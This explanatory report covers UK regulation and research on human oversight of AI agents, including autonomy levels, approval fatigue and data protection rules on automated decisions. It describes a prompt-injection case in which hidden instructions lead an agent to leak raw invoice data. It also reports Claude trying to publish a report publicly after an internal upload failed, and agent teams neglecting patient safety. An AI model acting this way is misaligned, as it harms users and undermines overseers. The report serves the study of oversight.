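# Human oversight of AI agents in the UK

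## AI agents, human oversight and the UK's regulators

An AI agent is software, built on an artificial intelligence model, that pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions. It chooses and takes actions such as sending messages, running code or making payments. Human oversight means the ways people understand, check, correct and stop what an agent does. The United Kingdom has no general statute on AI, so the duty to oversee an agent comes from broader law on data protection, consumers, finance and other matters. Several regulators apply that law, each within its own remit.

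### What makes software an agent

If a patient's dental appointment clashes with a meeting, a chatbot might write a message to the surgery, but the patient still has to send it. The surgery may already use fixed-rule automation, such as a program that texts every patient the day before and cancels the booking if the reply is "C". That program can act, but it only follows rules set by a programmer, so it can't handle a reply asking for Thursday instead. An AI agent is given a goal, such as moving the appointment to a free afternoon next week. It works out a plan, reads the patient's calendar, opens the surgery's booking page, picks a slot and submits the form. It then checks the result and tries another slot if no confirmation arrives.

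In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their digital work, distinguishes agents from assistants by their use of a "plan–act loop". In this loop, an agent uses the information it finds to finish a task of several steps, often by calling on other software. Looking up live information does not by itself make software an agent, since many assistants can search the web. To run the loop, an agent needs some ability to plan, access to tools such as web services and apps, and a memory of earlier actions and their results. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, carries data in and out of it.

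The DRCF's formal definitions are looser than this description. It defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments" and agentic AI as "systems of AI agents that behave and interact autonomously to achieve their objectives". Under the second definition, agentic AI involves more than one agent. The DRCF's example is a travel system in which a supervisor agent waits for other agents to book the accommodation before it hands work to the agents that book flights. Many people also use the term for a single agent working with limited human direction. In its October 2025 call for views on the subject, the DRCF itself described agentic AI as systems that can make decisions and start actions without direct human prompts, and did not mention multiple agents.

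The regulators did not try to agree on one definition of an AI agent, and they included agents built on any kind of algorithm, not only on the large language models behind chatbots. The lack of a single definition matters less than it would in a country with an AI statute, because UK duties mostly depend on what an organisation does, such as processing personal data or selling insurance, whatever it calls its software.

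### Five levels of autonomy

Agents differ a good deal in how much they do alone. The DRCF sorts AI services into five levels.

| Level | What the system does | Example or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Responds to a request, with no initiative, memory or outside action | Summarises a document |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools and proposes the next move, which the person carries out | Searches the web or consults a calendar |
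| Operator | Handles a bounded workflow from start to finish once a person authorises it, copes with routine exceptions and reports back | Submits an expense claim |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates longer work without constant prompts, within set limits | A person approves high-impact decisions |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Kill switches and budget limits |

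In March 2026 the DRCF placed most working deployments at the assistant and operator levels and called the top two levels largely theoretical. Agents have become more capable since then, so this assessment applies only to March 2026.

The forum cites three researchers at the University of Washington for the idea of levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names each level after the *user's* role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, where the agent has most autonomy, observer. The term "operator" can be confusing because it means a person keeping close control in that scheme, but software running a whole workflow in the DRCF's table.

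The researchers' labels matter less for oversight than their main argument, which is that autonomy is a deliberate design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A company can make a very capable model ask permission before every step, or let a poor one use a payment system unsupervised. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), makes the same point and adds that it matters who chooses: the developer, the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use) or the end user. If an agent runs unsupervised, someone decided that it should, and a regulator can ask them why.

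### In the loop, on the loop and after the event

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. The dental agent, for example, finds a slot and waits for the patient to accept it. The DRCF says this approval is meant to keep ultimate authority over important choices with a person, and stresses the need to put it at the right point. A designer might require it when the agent needs payment details or is about to open a new source of data. The regulators warn of "consent fatigue", in which users tire of reading requests and begin to agree automatically, so requiring approval for every trivial step can weaken the checks on important ones.

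A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can intervene. Many current products let a user pause an agent or inspect its actions as they happen, but how useful these controls are depends on how fast the agent acts. In one of the DRCF's examples, a shopping agent might collect personal data from several sources, compare products, accept terms, pay and pass data to a courier almost simultaneously, without the user experiencing any of these as a separate decision. A person watching would have very little opportunity to intervene.

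Some agents run with no real-time oversight, and people find out what happened from logs or from the effects. Companies that answered the DRCF's call for views said that monitoring every step of a decision involving many agents was impractical, and suggested that oversight should concentrate on outputs and outcomes instead. This seems reasonable for tasks that are easy to reverse, such as sorting help-desk tickets. The argument is much weaker for an agent that manages an inbox. The DRCF itself raises the risk that such an agent might send passwords or confidential emails to the wrong person, and the harm would be done before anybody read the log.

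One product can combine all three arrangements. The DRCF describes a hypothetical retailer's customer assistant that can issue vouchers and change orders within preset spending limits, and passes other cases to staff. It might process a small refund without human review but refer a large one to a member of staff.

### What an overseer needs

A person in or on the loop can oversee an AI agent only if they have information about what it is doing, enough time to consider it, the competence to judge it, the authority to overrule it, and a working way to stop or undo its actions. These conditions depend on each other. For example, a claims handler who has a perfect log of an agent's activity but must ask a manager before halting a payment has little power to intervene.

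Human overseers can get the information they need only if the system is designed to provide it. The DRCF uses the term "observability" for a deployer's ability to understand what is happening inside a system from its outputs, which include logs of interactions and reasoning steps, traces of which agent took which action, and measures of use. Observability is harder to achieve in systems of many agents, because a flaw in one agent can spread to the others, making its source hard to find.

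Whether reviewers have enough time depends partly on staffing. An employee who must clear several hundred approvals a day has little time for each, regardless of the written procedure. Competent reviewers understand both the task and the agent's known weaknesses, since someone who has never seen how an agent fails will struggle to recognise a failure. Reviewers also need the authority to intervene. Where a decision is significant or has legal effects for someone, the DRCF wants human involvement that is "not tokenistic but genuinely capable of oversight and intervention".

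Oversight also requires a way to stop an agent. A kill switch shuts a system down at once, a budget limit caps what it can spend, and an administrator can withdraw its access to an account or database. In an early 2026 report on agentic AI, the data protection regulator, the ICO, gave examples of poorly implemented systems that raise the risk of harm, including those with no measures to secure access or to monitor or stop activity. A kill switch can prevent further payments but can't reverse one already made, and no control can retrieve an email that a stranger has read. For actions that can't be undone, approval beforehand is close to the only form of oversight that works.

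The people who oversee an AI agent rarely build the tools they use to do it. The DRCF describes a "many hands problem", in which accountability is split among the company that makes the model, the company that turns it into a product and the organisation that deploys it. It suggests that model providers build the foundations for monitoring, logging and emergency shutdown, that system providers adapt them to particular risks, and that deployers run the oversight day to day. If the providers did not build in logging, the deployer may have no logs to read, but this does not improve its legal position. The ICO holds that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. According to the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, Karen Croxson of the competition regulator said that businesses are likewise responsible under consumer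 law for what their agents say and do.

### Who regulates what

The DRCF is a voluntary forum that began in 2020, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026). It is not an AI regulator, and the legal powers stay with its four members.

The Information Commission, which until 2026 was the Information Commissioner's Office and keeps the initials ICO, has the widest reach of these regulators because it oversees the use of personal data by companies and public bodies across the whole economy. An agent in any industry falls within its remit if it reads customer records or decides who gets credit.

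The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets standards for how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a separate regime makes named senior managers accountable for parts of the business. The DRCF reported in March 2026 that the FCA had no specific requirements for AI agents. The FCA's general rules apply when a firm uses an agent to price a product, sort insurance claims or give advice. The Bank of England, which is not a member of the DRCF, focuses on the financial soundness of banks and insurers and the stability of the financial system. It and the FCA jointly run a survey of AI use and co-chair an industry group on AI.

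Ofcom regulates telecoms, broadcasting and online safety. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it regulates search services and services on which users share content with each other. An agent that searches more than one website or database may count as a search service, but the DRCF notes that this depends on the facts of each case.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law and is the main enforcer of consumer law. It can decide whether a business has broken consumer law, and impose fines or order redress, without first going to court. It can also place special requirements on technology firms with entrenched market power.

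Many sectors also have their own regulators. For example, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers software that counts as a medical device, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority covers law firms in England and Wales. The AI Security Institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced models. It is often mentioned alongside the regulators but is not one itself, and a member of the House of Lords complained in July 2026 that it has no power to compel companies to engage with it.

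The DRCF's imaginary retailer shows how these remits overlap. Its assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and handles refunds, and it may fall under four regulators, none of which is responsible for the whole product. If the assistant decides on credit automatically, it raises a question for the ICO. If it recommends store credit or insurance, the FCA may have an interest. If it pulls prices from rival websites, Ofcom might have to consider whether it is a search service. A misleading refund process or an exchange of sensitive prices with competitors would concern the CMA.

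### Why there is no general AI statute

This arrangement is deliberate. The UK regulates AI in the context of its use and has no legislation covering it as a technology, as Elizabeth Rough (2026) explains in *AI regulation in the UK*, a briefing from the House of Commons Library, Parliament's research service. The policy dates from March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper (a statement of policy proposals) called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

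*Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a guide from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), lists the white paper's five principles. AI should be safe, secure and robust, and organisations should be suitably open about how they use it and able to explain what it does. They should also use it fairly, make someone accountable for it, and give people a way to challenge harmful outcomes and have them put right. The list does not mention human oversight by name, though an organisation could hardly be accountable for an agent, or let anyone contest its decisions, without some. The principles had no statutory force, and ministers asked existing regulators to apply them rather than proposing a new one. According to *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, by the law firm CMS, ministers believed that a cross-sector law with a single AI regulator, on the model of the European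 Union's AI Act, would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond quickly and proportionately to new technology.

A Commons committee argued in 2023 that the government's plan to have regulators pay "due regard" to the principles already pointed to a tightly focused AI bill, Computer Weekly reported. The committee feared that without one, the EU's law would become the standard by default. No AI bill followed, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 has kept the sectoral approach. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) applied that approach to agents, writing that the vast majority of AI, "including agentic AI tools", should be regulated at the point of use.

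Ministers defend regulating AI sector by sector by arguing that AI in drug discovery and AI in a classroom raise different problems, which specialists understand better than a general regulator would. In the July 2026 Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer replied that this approach leaves gaps in accountability and lacks clarity and consistency. Agents seem to strengthen the peer's argument, because a single agent operates across sectors, unlike a diagnostic tool or a fraud filter. The DRCF exists partly to deal with such overlaps, but as a voluntary forum it can coordinate only the powers its members already have.

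The 2023 principles therefore remain policy, and the DRCF still cited the white paper as a basis for the UK's approach in March 2026. The government has become less certain that the approach will last. "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient," a spokesperson said in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). By December, ministers were prioritising an international agreement over any dedicated domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

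### What binds and what does not

The UK has no single statute on human oversight of AI agents, so a company has to work out its duties from many documents that look alike but differ greatly in legal force.

Statutes, which Parliament makes and courts and regulators enforce, rank highest. One example is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions were in force by February 2026, as the law firm Osborne Clarke noted in its *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). Binding rules rank below statutes, and regulators make them under powers from Parliament. The FCA's Consumer Duty is in this category, and the FCA can fine firms that break it.

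Guidance sets out how a regulator understands the law and what it expects to see. The CMA has published guidance on using AI agents in compliance with consumer law. A business that departs from guidance does not necessarily break the law, but it will need another way to show that it complied. The ICO is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. A statutory code is guidance that legislation requires a regulator to write, and it carries more weight in a dispute than guidance on an ordinary web page.

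Foresight papers explore what may happen and impose no obligations. The DRCF says in *The Future of Agentic AI* that readers should not treat the paper as a sign of any member's current or future policy. The ICO describes its own report on agents as "early thoughts". Both papers use scenario planning, which the ICO describes in *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* as imagining a range of plausible futures to identify and manage key uncertainties. The regulators' four scenarios combine high or low capability with high or low adoption, and range from "scarce simple agents" to "ubiquitous agents".

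The wording of a document is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. *The Future of Agentic AI* states that "Organisations must ensure a human in the loop in certain circumstances", and data protection law does require this. The same paper recommends clear thresholds for when an agent has to seek human approval, but in general this is advice, not a legal requirement. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems, a principle set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This principle also uses "must", but it is not yet law and does not legally bind companies.

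### Acting before harm

Much of what UK regulators have done about AI agents so far is non-binding. They have few cases to punish, and the technology changes faster than rules do. This kind of work is usually called proactive governance. A regulator acts before harm occurs, through research, early guidance, testing schemes or warnings, instead of waiting for a breach and then taking enforcement action.

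The research consists of the foresight papers. Early guidance includes the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a November 2026 page of expectations addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Warnings can be public and fairly pointed. That same month, the four DRCF members wrote jointly to ministers about personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. The DRCF (2026) published the letter with the regulators' expectations of firms bringing such products to market.

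Regulators get closest to the products through testing schemes such as sandboxes, where a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision before or during its launch. The ICO runs a sandbox for innovative uses of personal data. The FCA has a "Supercharged Sandbox" for experiments and a scheme called AI Live Testing for firms at the point of deployment. In October 2025 the DRCF added a Thematic Innovation Hub, with agents as its first subject, so that regulators could "engage earlier with innovators" (DRCF, 2026). A bill announced in May 2026 would create new legal powers for sandboxes, according to the law firm RPC (*Part 1 – UK AI regulation*).

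There are two reasons to be cautious about these schemes. Sandboxes and hubs only reach firms that apply, and careless firms are probably less likely to apply. The schemes are also meant to promote innovation. RPC reads the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 as steering regulators away from enforcement and towards actively promoting AI innovation, and the DRCF describes regulation as an "enabler" of innovation. A regulator can want a product to succeed and still insist on a working stop button, but these aims will sometimes conflict. The FCA has committed to publishing an evaluation of AI Live Testing by the end of March 2027.

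## How well people supervise automated systems and AI agents

Putting a person in or on the loop helps only if that person notices when something goes wrong. Researchers have studied this for more than forty years, with mostly discouraging results. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to check it less and less. Studies of AI agents from 2025 and 2026 mostly found similar results, though these varied a good deal with what the supervisor could see and how rare the dangerous actions were.

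### Research before AI agents

In "Ironies of Automation", a paper about the operators of industrial processes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, if it fails, take over or call someone more experienced. Reliable automation makes both jobs harder. Someone who rarely runs the process by hand gets little practice at it, and a system that hardly ever fails gives the person monitoring it little to look at. A passage quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) describes experiments from around 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens.

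Later laboratory researchers used the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research, reporting that people often defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for information themselves. How far they defer depends on their trust in the system, their workload and how reliable the system is. Adding a person doesn't guarantee a better result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

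In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that called for human oversight of government algorithms, and found that they rarely cited evidence that such oversight worked. Those that did discuss evidence, including 2020 guidance from the ICO, mostly expressed reservations about human oversight. Drawing on this evidence, Green concluded that people could not reliably supervise algorithms in the way these policies required. Green also argued that the policies could do harm, because a promise of human review made it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and shifted the blame for mistakes onto junior staff.

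Green was writing about tools that give one recommendation about one person, such as the risk scores judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant. An AI agent may take many actions for each one a person looks at, so Green's argument seems to apply at least as strongly to agents.

### Finding an agent's mistakes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran three studies of 12 people each on checking the work of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, employees of a large technology firm gave the agent several jobs at once and could correct it as it worked. Excluding runs that hit time limits or technical faults, person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed the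 agent's log, which listed three items as added to the basket when only two had been.

The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Twelve people are too few to say how large these effects are, but misplaced confidence also appeared in a larger experiment.

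In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two more. In the other two, it passed the check but broke one of the requirements (a silent defect). Although the instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one.

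The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had resolved the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The six beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, while the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%. Participants who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. This suggests that when deployers choose reviewers, knowledge of the task matters more than familiarity with the tool.

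### Approving actions one at a time

Many products rely on people to approve an agent's actions, which is a narrower job than checking finished work. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless by themselves. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can see the problem only if they know where the file came from.

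The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, split them among four approval screens and collected 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
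| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference in results between the last two screens, which showed the same facts, could be due to chance.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, about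 eight seconds each. A third of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

The worst figures come from the US company Anthropic, which tested the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses a model to screen each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

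Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they may have felt they had nothing to lose. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

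These refusal rates differ so much partly because danger was more common in some studies than in others. Half the requests were unsafe in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and seven of the 18 actions went too far in Yan's study, but each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command among a run of ordinary ones. The participants and tasks also differed. This explanation fits Bainbridge's point about monitoring for rare events, and a working deployment is probably closer to Anthropic's set-up, with long runs of routine requests.

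### What users do in practice

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the same Anthropic article. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They seem to treat a plan as a decision about their project and a permission prompt as an interruption. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off.

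This is approval fatigue, which the DRCF calls consent fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since they may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. A company that widens an agent's permissions because staff always click "yes" could be making this mistake.

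Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions individually, but they still pay attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Over a similar span, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) in which users interrupted it rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions show only that users were watching at those moments, not how many serious errors they missed.

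The company also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other businesses had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was lower on complex work (67% of actions) than on simple work (87%). A Claude model made these classifications with limited information about the customers' systems, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering. The figures are weak evidence about agents in, for example, insurance or retail.

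Programmers correct their agents often. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites research on 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final version. Programmers can often test code by running it, while someone reviewing letters to customers has no equivalent test.

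### Agents that supervise other agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that having AI agents check one another, an obvious response if human attention is scarce, often fails. The researchers compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Doing both was impossible on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between the goals. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, and the researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times.

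Teams of agents using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, built software with a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of software built by single agents. For two weaker models, the gap was about five points or less. On another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. A company therefore can't safely predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent or from a team's results on another task.

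The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because the problem seems to be someone else's. On the sepsis task, agents in teams tested the finished software less often and, when they did notice harm to patients, were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on that task, though the link was weaker for the recommender.

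Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Group chats helped only some models. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the project, helped more, but the effect varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams of every model back to the level of single agents.

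The experiments used only Claude models, and the safety lead was an AI agent, so they don't show that naming a human would have the same effect. Still, the concept of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on human bystanders, and the FCA's senior managers regime follows a similar logic. Automated supervision also depends on others being able to follow what models do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

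### How much one reviewer can check

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one, roughly the time people took with the more detailed screens in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Checking every action would take 16.7 hours, more than two people could do in a full working day. Checking only the riskiest 5% (100 actions) would take 50 minutes.

The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 are harmful, and the reviewer stops three-quarters of the harmful actions they see, about the best rate in that study. If the sorting sends the reviewer 18 of the 20, 13 or 14 get stopped. If it sends only ten, seven or eight get stopped and the other 12 or 13 go ahead. The reviewer couldn't tell these two situations apart, because they never see the actions the sorting misses. A random sample of the other 1,900 actions would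 eventually reveal the difference, but if ten of those were harmful, a daily sample of 50 would find only about one every four days.

The three-quarters figure is also optimistic, because 50 minutes is longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective attention, and 100 checks is well past the point where the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers fell to about 5%. At that rate, the reviewer would stop about one of the 18 harmful actions. Splitting the work into short sessions might help, but none of these studies tested that.

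### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Of the usual remedies, asking people to approve only the riskier actions has the most direct evidence. In one arm of Yan's experiment, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, close to the 59.6% among people asked to review every action, and answered ten prompts instead of 18. But they still approved nearly half of the excessive actions, even though the model had referred all of them.

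Letting a model block actions outright avoids that weakness. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that a safety system had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

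Limits on permissions have a mixed record. Another 35 of Yan's participants wrote their own standing rules on spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. Stricter limits that software enforces without asking for approval look more promising. Hossain and colleagues built a gate that traces where data came from and blocks any action that breaks the user's instructions or lacks enough evidence. It cut one agent's rate of harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

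An agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user wanted, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* experienced. Agents are also built to try another way after a refusal. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check stopped it.

Making actions reversible is an attractive idea, but it has had very little testing. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, but none of these studies measured whether this changes people's decisions. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could save a lot of time. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a reviewer for the agent with 2,000 actions a day would need to approve only 16 of them, which would take eight minutes.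 The share could be much higher for an agent whose main job is to send emails or make payments.

Logs help people who have time to read them. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, they reduced unsafe approvals but more than doubled the time per decision compared with a short description. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues that interfaces should replace the step-by-step record with one that groups actions under the user's goals, so that people supervise the terms of the delegation rather than each action. The consequence summaries that Hossain and colleagues tested are a step towards such an interface.

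A deployer could also plant test errors among real requests to see whether reviewers catch them. Researchers already use planted errors to measure supervision, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar test in which AI developers instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a controlled setting and report the percentage of attempts that their oversight catches. It rates the feasibility of this test as low to moderate.

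The evidence on whether planted errors keep reviewers alert is indirect. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved half the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a visible failure makes people more alert for only about one task, so planted errors would have to be frequent. Participants also saw their results halfway through, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, which may be due to the feedback or to practice.

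### Oversight by design and measurement

Some researchers accept most of this evidence and still defend human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) concedes that oversight "can fail easily", and offers a framework for designing it around the abilities that overseers and organisations need. Under this framework, oversight includes recognising failures, spotting manipulation and judging fairness. Approving individual actions is a small part of the work, so a reviewer who clicks through 97% of prompts may still be good at judging a plan.

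Experimental evidence supports this position. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the worst screen and the best, with the same kinds of request and volunteers from the same source. They also report that earlier research on agents facing manipulative websites, apparently *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), showed that human oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but demanded some attention and mental effort.

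*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that someone has to judge an agent's behaviour while it runs. Agents are built for flexible use, so nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance, and people who check only an agent's final output will miss some of its errors.

Green's own proposal is closer to this view than the criticism suggests. Green would let governments keep human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works. It would then need public review and approval. A company could apply a similar test to an AI agent by measuring what share of dangerous actions its reviewers stop, how many harmless ones they refuse, and how both figures change over a shift. Some actions, such as large payments that nobody can reverse, would fail that test, because even the best screen in the study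 by Hossain and colleagues let through about a quarter of unsafe requests.

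## Automated decisions about people under data protection law

The UK's closest equivalent to a general test of human oversight is in data protection law. When an organisation uses personal data to make an important decision about someone, its duties depend on whether a person took a real part in that decision. The test applies in every industry and to all kinds of software, from a simple scoring formula to an AI agent that rejects job applicants. Parliament rewrote these rules in 2025 and gave organisations more freedom to make such decisions without human involvement.

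### From a prohibition to safeguards

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), inherited from the European Union, is the country's main law on personal data. Until February 2026, its Article 22 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The old text, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces, allowed such decisions only if they were necessary for a contract with the person, required or authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

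Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Article 22A defines which decisions the rules cover, and Article 22B restricts those that use sensitive data. Article 22C requires safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation. The new articles came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that the new rules do not apply retroactively.

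The UK GDPR allows organisations to use personal data only on certain grounds, called lawful bases. One of them, legitimate interests, requires an organisation to weigh its own reasons against the effect on the person. Under the old Article 22, an employer could not rely on this basis to let software reject applicants without human involvement. Now it can, and according to Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment*, the ICO thinks it is likely to be the most appropriate basis for automated hiring decisions. The Act does not let organisations make such decisions under a newer basis, "recognised legitimate interest", which covers a list of pre-approved public interest purposes and requires no weighing.

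### Which decisions count

The new articles apply when software makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no one was meaningfully involved in it. The UK GDPR does not define "decision". In draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator reads the word broadly, as a conclusion reached after some analysis that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.)

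Software that only applies a rule set by a person does not make a decision of its own. If a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the shop made that decision, even though a machine rejects other cards. But if a lettings platform analyses someone's rental history, ratings and behaviour and then refuses them a lease, the software has assessed the person, and the ICO counts the refusal as a decision. AI agents will often make decisions of this kind, because people give them goals instead of rules. For example, an agent told to find reliable tenants has to work out for itself who seems reliable.

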